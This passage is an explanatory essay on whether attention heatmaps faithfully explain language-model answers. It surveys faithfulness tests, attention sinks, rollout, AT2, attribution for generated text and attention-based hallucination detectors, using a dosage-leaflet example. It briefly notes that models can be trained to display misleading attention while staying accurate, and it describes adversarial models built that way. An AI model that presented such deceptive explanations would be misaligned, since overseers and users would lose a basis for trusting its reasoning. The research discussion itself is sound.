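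The other objection is that attention may provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the model condenses their weights into a single number, so many combinations of weights would be expected to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that in the published question-answering examples, the substitute weights fall on another occurrence of the correct word. One example says in separate sentences that John and Sandra each travelled to the garden, then asks where Sandra is. A model can use either occurrence of "garden" to output the word, but a person deciding whether to believe the answer has reason to care which one it used, because John's location is no evidence of Sandra's.

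Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on recurrent models with two-way classification tasks. They scored the models by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word equal weight. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia (telling chronic from acute anaemia in hospital notes), from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, and only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews. The loss was under 0.01 on the two news tasks, which included the hockey and baseball posts where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, arguing that attention explains nothing if the model doesn't need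 it. This is a fair criticism of the earlier experiments, but it also raises a problem for anyone who reads heatmaps, because a model can produce a sharp-looking map for a task on which attention makes almost no difference, and the reader can't tell this from the map.

To measure how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were much the same each time on SST, but they varied widely for patients without diabetes. This variation makes the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising. But it also means that two models trained in the same way could assign quite different weights to the words of the same text.

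To meet their own objection about free-standing weights, they trained complete adversarial models. Each had to imitate the original model's predictions while moving its attention weights as far as possible from the original's. Training minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ rewards different weights more. Such models exist. One on IMDB differed from the original by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 and scored 0.906, which is no worse than the original. One on Diabetes had a divergence of 0.409 and exactly matched the original's 0.775. Going further was costly on Diabetes, where a divergence of 0.646 brought F1 down to 0.690, but nearly free on SST. So Jain and Wallace were right that very different weights can accompany the same predictions, though their search on single texts exaggerated how easily this happens. In a review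 praising the "brilliant and moving performances" of two actors, their method put all the attention on one incidental word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

The remaining test was a diagnostic network, a simple model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied it with fixed attention weights from various sources. If the weights mark words that matter for the task, they should help even a model that cannot use context. The F1 scores were:

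| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were more useful than those the simple network learned on its own, and on three tasks they were far more useful than the adversary's. On Anemia, the adversary's weights did just as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that most Anemia cases are positive and contain a few telltale words, so the adversary's weights stayed closer to the originals than on the other tasks. Equal weights scored 0.873 on Anemia, which left little room for a difference.

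The most impressive-looking result, 0.503 against 0.753 on Diabetes, somewhat overstates the case, because the adversarial model that supplied those weights was itself a worse model, with a score that had dropped to 0.690. IMDB gives a cleaner comparison. The adversary scored 0.905 there, as good as the original, yet the simple network reached only 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

These results refute the idea that learned attention weights are arbitrary. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a simple network's success with a set of weights shows that the weights mark informative words, but does not show that the recurrent model relied on those words. The IMDB adversary is also troubling for users, because it classified reviews as accurately as the original model, yet a map of its attention would have been a poor guide to what matters in a review. A user who knew only that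 the model was accurate could not have told whether its attention map was a good guide.

### Removing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention a less demanding test. They ignored how earlier layers had mixed the words together and asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention step. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Their models sorted questions into ten topics and predicted review ratings. Some applied attention to words and others to whole sentences.

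Removing the vector with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing one at random. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. These results are some evidence that attention weights explain an output. But even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged in about 86% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset, even though the texts typically had ten sentences or fewer.

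Serrano and Smith next removed vectors in order of rank, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, which here means how fast the decision score changes as each attention weight changes. In every model that mixed information between words, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, and "by no means a fail-safe" one.

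Researchers later found the same pattern when they deleted words from the input itself. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) tested five kinds of network, including the transformer BERT with an extra attention layer on top. Deleting the most attended word changed only 5.4% or 8.4% of decisions on average, depending on how the model computed its attention scores. Choosing the word by the best standard ranking, which multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, raised those figures to only 8.2% and 11.7%.

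Those last figures are a reason for caution about what removal tests measure. Redundancy in the texts is probably the main reason that no ranking finds a single word whose removal changes many decisions. Serrano and Smith make the same point about a question on sport, in which several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic. Suppose the leaflet printed the six-tablet limit both at the top and in a summary box. Deleting either one would leave the chatbot's answer at 1,200 mg, but that would not show that the chatbot had ignored the line the heatmap highlighted, since a line can influence an answer without being necessary for it. This objection applies less to the comparison between rankings, because redundancy makes the task harder for every ranking, and attention still did worse than gradients in the models that mixed information.

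Serrano and Smith also note that their method depends on a small set of possible outputs. When a model writes free text, almost any deletion may alter some word of the output, so a changed output is weak evidence of which words were important.

### Highlighted words that count against the output

A word can also matter by counting against the output. Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap uses the same colour for words that support the output and words that oppose it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. Their faithfulness violation test removes the part of the input with the largest weight and checks whether the model's confidence in its original prediction rises. If it does, that part had been counting against the prediction, and a viewer who took it as the model's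 reason for the prediction would be wrong.

This happened in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on a set of questions about images. In one review, a customer praised the "good service" and called something else "horrible garbage". The model classed the review as negative, and the attention weights did not show that the two phrases had opposite effects on the prediction. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the violations to 2%, 3% and 6%. Some of that improvement comes from the design of the test, because the product of a weight and its gradient approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero, which was one of the three ways Liu and colleagues removed parts of the input. They acknowledge that removal can give a model unnatural inputs, and they used more than one method to limit the problem. Violations became more common as they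 added layers to the models.

Standard measures of faithfulness mostly missed these cases, since they measure how much a highlighted word affects the output but not whether it pushes the model towards that output or away from it. Someone deciding whether to believe a statement needs to know the direction. Suppose the leaflet also said "Patients over 65 should not exceed four tablets", and the user is 70. A heatmap that highlighted this sentence would reassure her that the chatbot had taken her age into account. But the sentence may have pushed the model towards 800 mg and been outweighed by other material, in which case she would be treating the best evidence against the answer as a reason to accept it.

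### Attention and causal explanation

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, draw on the philosophy of science to reach a more sweeping conclusion, that attention weights alone cannot causally explain what a model does. They start from James Woodward's interventionist account, on which a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. To establish this, an investigator must make what Woodward calls a surgical change, altering one factor while holding fixed the others that could affect the outcome. Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can change attention weights this way, because the weights result from a long series of calculations in earlier layers and work only in combination with them.

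The argument also counts against the experiments of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith, which on this view were not surgical either. Grimsley and colleagues add that an odd-looking map, such as the one highlighting "was", might still be faithful. They recommend that researchers look to non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones.

This goes too far as a claim about what is possible. A programmer can set a model's attention weights to any values without changing any hidden state. Jain and Wallace did this when they shuffled the weights, so any change in the prediction was due to the weights. Grimsley and colleagues could reply that the combination of weights and hidden states might never occur when the model runs normally. That objection, which is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's, is a good reason for caution about what such an experiment shows, but it does not make the effect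 of the weights unknowable. Interventions inside networks have since become an established method. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes one in which researchers replace internal values from a model's run on one input with values from its run on another, and observe how the output changes.

It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that attention weights are among the causes of an output but are not enough to work out how it would have changed if the weights had been different, because an attention map leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply.

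### An explanation and a reason to trust

The two sides of the 2019 dispute agree on more of the facts than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several good explanations, and that the model may be unlikely to compute their substitute weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that models with quite different attention can make the same predictions, which they say should caution anyone looking for the one true, faithful account of a model. Both sides found that whether attention explains an output depends on the task. In a later summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter advise against any single verdict on attention and urge researchers to test the model and task they are working with. The two sides still disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the wider debate as unlikely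 to end soon.

For scientific purposes, Wiegreffe and Pinter have the stronger case in that disagreement. A researcher may want to know whether a model has learned to pick out words related to diabetes. If its attention weights tend to favour such words, she has learned something true about the model, and it remains true even if another model has different weights. She can look at thousands of texts, so occasional misleading maps have little effect on her conclusion. If she suspects that a map is incomplete, she can run another experiment.

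The user with the leaflet draws a stronger conclusion from one map of one answer. She infers from the bright dosage line that the model used it, and from the blank areas that nothing unsuitable played an important part. An explanation that is only one of several does not support the second inference. If the uploaded file ended with a stranger's comment recommending 1,200 mg for every painkiller, the comment might have influenced the answer as much as the dosage line did, through vectors at other positions. "It used the dosage line" would be a correct explanation and might satisfy a researcher, but the user would have missed a reason to doubt the answer.

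The map does not show whether the dosage line would have led to the same answer without the comment. To find that out, someone would have to delete the comment and ask the chatbot again. If the answer stayed the same, the comment arguably does no harm, because people often hold a belief for both a good reason and a bad one, and the good reason may be enough to justify it. Jain and Wallace similarly concede that a sufficient but incomplete explanation may be acceptable in some settings and problematic in others, and relying on a dose is surely one of the problematic ones.

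Tutek and Šnajder contrast two views of how often maps can be unfaithful before a user should stop relying on them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours models simple enough to understand directly, holds that if even a small fraction of a model's explanations are misleading, nobody can trust the others. Zachary Lipton allows that people can trust a model that makes mistakes if humans would make mistakes on the same cases. Rudin's standard seems too strict, since people reasonably rely on thermometers and witnesses that are occasionally wrong. But it has some appeal here because a misleading map looks just like a faithful one. If the violation rate that Liu and colleagues found on Yelp reviews held for the user's leaflet, the brightest passage would have counted against the answer about three times in ten, and she couldn't tell from the map when this had happened. Developers can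 also train a model to display misleading attention while keeping it about as accurate.

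## What attention maps leave out in large transformers

The recurrent models in the 2019 dispute had a single set of attention weights between the text and the prediction. Chatbots have many more. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model by current standards, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token it writes. Step 1 of the argument from the attention map, that the map shows what the answer was based on, is harder to defend for such a model, even within a single head.

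### Why a weight is not a contribution

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Suppose a head attends to two tokens. The first has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, so its contribution has length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, so its contribution has length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A heatmap of the weights would colour the first token nine times as strongly, although the second contributes more than five times as much.

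In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured how much this matters in BERT, an early transformer that reads text but does not hold conversations. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through it and compared each attention weight with the length of the weighted vector. In an average head, the lengths of the unweighted vectors typically varied by about 22% either side of their mean. Even in the head where they varied most, the longest was about 13 times the shortest, compared with 50 times in the invented example. So for ordinary words, the weight is usually a tolerable guide to the size of the contribution within one head.

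Attention weight was a poor guide to contribution for punctuation and for the markers that separate passages in BERT's input. These received very large weights, but their vectors tended to be short where the weights were large, so their contributions were generally small. A contribution's length doesn't fully determine its effect either, because two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long one may make no difference to whether the model writes "1,200".

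The mixing of information between words, which was a problem in the recurrent models, also builds up from layer to layer in a transformer. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the model needs to use "key" and ignore "cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. Spearman's correlation between the two, which has the same scale as Kendall's τ, averaged 0.69 in the first layer, fell to about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and reached only 0.29 in the last. By then the vectors all contained much of the same information, and the attention weights were spread almost evenly.

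Feed-forward networks add information that attention weights don't show. Researchers commonly think these networks hold much of a model's factual knowledge. If the user's question names the brand of painkiller, a feed-forward network may add the brand's usual maximum dose to the vector at that name. A later attention head can then carry the dose to the position where the model writes its answer. The attention map would highlight the brand name, even though the name itself doesn't contain the dose.

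Different heads in the same model can also attend to different parts of a text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave a small open model, Phi-3.5-mini, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The model correctly answered 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. A programmer could truthfully show the user the attention map of any of these three heads. Averaging over all heads avoids the choice, but earlier work by some of the same researchers found that the average identified the influential passages well in some models and very badly in others.

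### Attention sinks

Large models also put much of their attention on tokens that carry almost no information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink by this mismatch between weight and meaning. The usual example is the first token of the text, which is often just a start marker. In LLaMA and other widely used models, it often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

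The most common explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing is relevant. If most of that attention goes to a token with a tiny value vector, the head's output is also tiny and the text's representation passes through almost unchanged. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives the small output from the fact that a weighted average of vectors can't be longer than the weighted average of their lengths. If a head puts 0.95 of its weight on a vector of length 0.1 and the rest on vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.145.

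Attention sinks complicate heatmaps, and there is no clean way to correct for them. Suppose a head puts 0.90 of its weight on the first token, which is the sink, 0.04 on the dosage line and 0.06 on the rest of the leaflet. The unadjusted map has one bright spot at the beginning and is nearly blank elsewhere. If the programmer removes the sink and rescales the other weights, the dosage line gets 40% and looks like the head's main focus, which reassures the user even though the head was close to idle.

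Removing the first token from an attention map may not remove every attention sink. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) averaged maps over all heads and layers and found that several later tokens also consistently drew high attention. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that some tokens in the middle of the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. A full stop after the dosage line could be bright on the map because it is one of these sinks.

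A programmer also can't assume that every sink is inert. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process sound and video, and found that the small vectors at sinks still had structure and that adding information to them improved performance. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. So a bright patch on the map might mark a token that has no effect or one that has a large effect, and the weights alone don't show which. Some newer designs add a gate that adjusts a head's output directly, and Su and colleagues report that this weakens sinks. How a map looks therefore depends partly on engineering decisions unrelated to the leaflet.

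### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a repair for the mixing problem, which they called attention rollout. It traces attention back through the layers to the original words. A transformer adds each attention step's output to the vector that went in, so rollout assumes that half of a token's new vector comes from its old one and half from the tokens it attended to:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

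Here W is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads, and I is the table that assigns each token entirely to itself. Multiplying these tables from the last layer down to the first gives each input token a share in the final vector.

Suppose the answer's position gives "tablets" a weight of 0.8 in the second layer, and "tablets" gives "six" a weight of 0.6 in the first. Rollout halves these weights and multiplies them, so this path attributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the final vector to "six". Rollout then adds up the contributions of all such paths. A plain map of the second layer would show nothing at "six" unless the answer's position attended to it directly. A variant, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could pass from each word to the answer.

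In the six-layer model, rollout raised the final layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. Rollout barely helped in a small pretrained model that classified film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it can't represent a word that counts against the output.

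Attention rollout has done worse on models that write text. Abnar and Zuidema warned that it would favour early tokens in these models, because later positions can look back at earlier ones but not the reverse. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and tested whether it found the passage containing the answer to a reading question. Rollout's average precision was 23.1 out of 100, against 73.7 for the method the paper introduces. The comparison may favour the paper's own method, and rollout had to be modified because it was designed for classifiers, but the gap is large. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows a likely reason. In Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, sinks dominated the rollout maps so much that maps of different sentences were hard to tell apart, which means a map gives little information about the particular text the model was reading.

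Researchers still use attention rollout, but they make more modest claims for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention could pass influence between inputs, and states that it does not track exactly how the hidden states change.

### Learning how much each head counts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues took a different approach. They gave up the assumption that attention weights mean anything in themselves and asked how well the weights predict the effect of removing text. Their method, AT2, gives the *i*th part of the input, such as a sentence of the leaflet, the score

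scoreᵢ = Σ θₕ · attentionₕ(i)

where the sum runs over every head *h* in every layer, attentionₕ(i) is the weight that head *h* gave to that part, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is a learned number for how far that head's attention predicts influence. A head that mostly feeds a sink should get a θ near zero.

To learn θ, the researchers had the model answer 2,000 training examples. They removed random parts of the input, half of it on average, and recorded how probable the original answer now was. They did this 32 times per example, for 64,000 runs in all, and adjusted θ until the scores of the remaining parts predicted these probabilities as well as possible. This training is done once for each model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of running the model once over the text.

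Random removal also works better than deleting one sentence at a time when information is repeated. Suppose a six-tablet limit is printed twice, and the chatbot answers 1,200 mg whenever at least one copy remains and never otherwise. Deleting either copy alone doesn't change the answer. But if each copy is missing half the time, including either one raises the chance of the answer from 50% to 100%, so each has a measured effect of 0.5.

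The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and questions about documents. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each answer, they removed the five parts with the highest scores and measured how much the answer's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores ranked random removals correctly. AT2 beat averaged attention and a gradient method throughout. It did about as well as a method that fits a separate model to each example using many removals, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Values of θ learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as values learned from the task. On questions that require combining two documents, the models answered more accurately when the researchers asked again with only the passages that AT2 scored highest.

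This is the best evidence so far that attention weights contain usable information about what a current kind of model relied on. It does not make ordinary heatmaps reliable, because it took tens of thousands of interventions to learn which heads to count. The test also closely resembles the training, since both define influence as the effect of removing a passage. And a passage can influence an answer without supporting it, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note. If the chatbot mistook the children's dose for the adult one, a perfect AT2 map would highlight the children's dose.

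### Attribution for generated text

Unlike a classifier's output, each word a chatbot writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a chatbot writes "The leaflet allows six tablets, so the maximum is 1,200 mg." When it writes "1,200", its own words "six tablets" may matter more than the leaflet does.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that importance scores for generated text have no fixed meaning without an "attribution contract" that specifies five things: which number the scores explain (such as the probability of a word), what stays fixed, which output is in question, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input can receive credit. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", but if only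 the prompt can, it goes to "black". Concluding from the first result that the prompt did not matter is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

To measure the effect, Nguyen took an open model's short answers to 120 factual questions and used a gradient method to divide credit for them among the input tokens. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, the standing instructions 10%, and the formatting markers 36%, much of it at a sink. When Nguyen restricted credit to the prompt, only about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same. These figures come from one model, short answers and a method that does not use attention weights, so an attention map might divide the credit differently. But every method requires a choice about which words can receive colour, and when a map covers only the leaflet, the user usually isn't told that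 this choice has been made.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the generated text instead of discarding it. Their method, CAGE, draws arrows to each generated sentence from everything before it, and the strengths of the arrows into a sentence sum to 1. It then multiplies the strengths along each path back to the prompt and adds the results. For example, if "1,200" gets 0.1 of its influence directly from the dosage line and 0.7 from the chatbot's earlier "six tablets", which got 0.9 from the dosage line, then the line's total influence is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73. A method that counts only direct influence would record 0.1.

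Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five existing scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the original answer became improbable. On this test of faithfulness, CAGE improved the scores by an average of 11% on two sets of retrieval and reading tasks and 16% on arithmetic problems. The 40% in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, which measured whether credit was spread evenly over the sentences a person would need to solve the problem. That test is closer to measuring plausibility, since a model may get the right answer without using all of those sentences. CAGE also sets negative influences to zero to keep the totals stable, so evidence that counted against the answer disappears from the graph.

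Tests of how well attention weights explain a model's output can mislead. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined a popular pair of tests that keep or remove each word with a probability set by its importance score. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more words, so it looks better at preserving the output. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the preservation test, while attention weights from the last layer kept about 17 and got 0.052. Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words.

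With that correction, last-layer attention did better than random scores at identifying words sufficient to preserve the output. The results for removal were much weaker. Averaged over five datasets, attention scored 0.77 against 0.78 for random in one model and 0.51 against 0.50 in the other. Those averages slightly understate attention's performance, because a single dataset with unusually large scores pulled attention down in the first model, and attention did better than random in seven of the ten comparisons across both models. Still, a user who saw such a map could not assume that the dim areas were unimportant. Even the better methods generally outperformed random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words.

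Huang and Chan's correction does not fix the other weakness of removal tests, which is that they give a model unnatural inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by building a new model, Steerling-8B. It learned to write by filling in masked words, so masked inputs are familiar to it, and masking a word is a fairer test of that word's effect. The model also passes its internal state through a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. Each output word's score is the exact sum of contributions from these concepts and a remainder that the system reports separately.

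The labels may be inexact even though the arithmetic is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a component labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Their company, Guide Labs, where Nguyen also works, reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That suggests a more inspectable design need not reduce performance much at this scale. But the design doesn't help users of the leading commercial chatbots, which were not built this way.

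### What the lit dosage line tells the user

If the heatmap shows averaged attention weights, the user can conclude that the model's heads, on average, gave more weight to the positions over the dosage line than to the rest of the leaflet while the model was writing "1,200", but not that the answer came from that line. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution methods, accepts attention maps for finding faults, such as a model that attends to empty padding, but rates them as risky explanations for end users.

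If the map comes from a method like AT2, and someone has tested that method on this model and this kind of document, she can make the stronger claim that removing the line would probably make the model less likely to answer 1,200 mg. That is a reasonable version of step 1, but it would be equally true if the model had misread the line.

Neither statement covers an answer that came from training. Suppose the model had learned the brand's usual limit from other texts and would have answered 1,200 mg whatever the leaflet said. The attention map might still highlight the dosage line more than the rest of the leaflet, because its words match the question best. The user could test this by changing "six" to "four" in her copy and asking again. If the answer changed to 800 mg, the model was using the leaflet, but if it stayed at 1,200 mg, the leaflet had not determined the figure.

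A removal-based score could reveal the same thing, since every sentence of the leaflet would score close to zero, but the display would need to show the scores' absolute size. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide the scores in their illustrations by the largest one, which is sensible for comparing sentences but would make the most influential sentence look bright even if its influence was negligible.

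She would then know that the answer did not depend on the leaflet, but she would not know where the model got it. Steerling-8B can retrieve training passages that it represents in a similar way to its output, and these might include an old leaflet for the same brand. Madsen and colleagues describe this as similarity, not causation. The user could read the old leaflet and judge it herself, but finding it would not show that the model learned the dose there or that the dose was still correct.

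## Attention patterns as signals of error

Attention weights may signal errors even when they explain an answer poorly. Researchers have used them to build many detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the supplied text.

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad statement as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 orders four out of five such pairs correctly, but a user can't tell from this figure how many of the statements the detector flags are wrong.

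### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model inventing details may attend less to the document and more to its own recent words. Each time the model writes a token, they calculate for every attention head

lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

where C is the average weight on a token of the supplied text and G is the average weight on a token of the answer so far. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a leaflet of 1,000 tokens and 0.2 on the ten tokens already written. Then C is 0.0008, G is 0.02 and the ratio is about 0.04. That looks low for a head that gave the leaflet most of its attention, so a ratio is informative only when compared with the same head's ratios for other answers.

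The main test model was LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small open chatbot from Meta with 1,024 heads. The method averages each head's ratio over a span of text and feeds the 1,024 averages to a logistic classifier. The classifier multiplies each average by a learned coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total *x* into a probability that the span is sound, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

To get training examples, the researchers had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, then marked the hallucinated passages. By its count, about half of the summaries and two thirds of the answers were correct. People who checked 70 of the summaries agreed with GPT-4o in 97% of cases.

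Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.853 when trained on the questions and tested on the summaries, and 0.820 the other way round. In those tests, the text was already divided into spans that were either wholly sound or wholly hallucinated, but the text users see isn't divided this way. When the classifier had to judge every run of eight tokens, its AUROC on the new task was only 0.66 in both directions. On the task it had been trained for, its AUROC was still about 0.86, so most of the drop came from combining unmarked text with a new task. Classifiers that read hidden states did about as well as Lookback Lens on marked spans in a new task but worse on unmarked text, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.59.

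Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to steer the model's writing. They sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one with the best score, and repeated this until the text was complete. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, this raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct from 49.0% to 58.6%, though it still judged about four in ten wrong. Generating extra candidates doesn't explain the improvement, because choosing among them with the hidden-state classifiers left the figure between 47.5% and 48.9%. A fairly weak signal may be enough here, since it only has to compare continuations of the same sentence and can be used many times.

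A person would find these ratios hard to use unaided because the learned coefficients differ in sign between heads. More attention to the document went with sound text for some heads, while more attention to the answer so far did for others. The 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave an AUROC of 0.754 on summaries, and the 100 with the most negative gave 0.744, compared with 0.853 for all the heads together. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that some heads tie the answer to the document while others keep it consistent with itself. A user who saw a heatmap with high attention on the leaflet would need to know which head it came from before taking this as a good sign. In practice, she would see only the classifier's score, not a heatmap.

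### Attention to the preceding token

Lookback Lens needs a thousand or more labelled examples. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal that requires no labelled examples. In some attention heads, the token being written puts heavy weight on the token just before it, and this weight tends to fall when the model writes something false. For example, when asked what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait, Llama-3.1 8B answered a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger, and the weight in one head of the 29th layer dropped sharply at "falcon". Most heads don't show this pattern, and averaging over all heads hides it.

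Their method, RAUQ, takes from each of the middle layers the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then calculates a confidence for each token:

cᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α)aᵢcᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token, aᵢ is the head's weight on the preceding token, cᵢ₋₁ is the confidence in that preceding token, and α is a fixed number, 0.2 for most of the models. Suppose "1,200" had a probability of 0.5 and the confidence in the token before it was 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.6, the confidence in "1,200" is 0.1 + 0.384 = 0.484. With a weight of 0.1, it falls to 0.164. The last term lets low confidence in one token lower the confidence in later ones. This is useful because a model can give a wrong word a low probability and then give high probabilities to the words that follow it. RAUQ averages −log cᵢ over the answer for each layer and reports the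 highest average.

Attention improved a measure of uncertainty based on the model's output but was a poor substitute for it. Across four models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, RAUQ's average AUROC was 0.716. Perplexity, a standard measure that uses only the probabilities of the words the model wrote, scored 0.710, and an earlier score calculated from attention alone scored 0.538. Selecting the informative heads improved the attention-only score, but not enough to match perplexity. On Llama-3.1 8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how much the remaining answers improve when the most uncertain ones are discarded, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal. The attention-only score with selected heads reached 0.144, perplexity 0.370 and RAUQ 0.413.

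On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 19 of the 20 answers that RAUQ rated most uncertain were wrong. Half of the 20 it rated least uncertain were also wrong, and most of those errors repeated common misbeliefs. A high uncertainty score was therefore strong evidence of a mistake, but a low score gave little reason to trust an answer, which is mostly what a user deciding whether to believe it needs. RAUQ would probably do better on ordinary questions, since TruthfulQA's were chosen to be misleading.

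### Concentrated and scattered attention

Other detectors measure only how attention is distributed, not which words receive it. Binkowski and colleagues built one, SinkProbe, that relies on attention sinks, the tokens that receive large weights despite carrying little meaning. For each head, it calculates the average weight that each token receives from the tokens after it, then gives the few highest averages to a logistic classifier. On four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven question datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896. It beat the other attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by less than 1.5%.

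The highest-scoring tokens were mostly special markers, spaces and punctuation, so SinkProbe can detect errors fairly well without showing anything about which part of a leaflet the model used. Binkowski and colleagues describe the signal as correlational. They also argue that sinks complicate Lookback Lens, because a sink in the prompt can draw attention to the prompt even when the model isn't using the document properly.

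van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's weights are from being equal. For T tokens, this divergence is

log T − H

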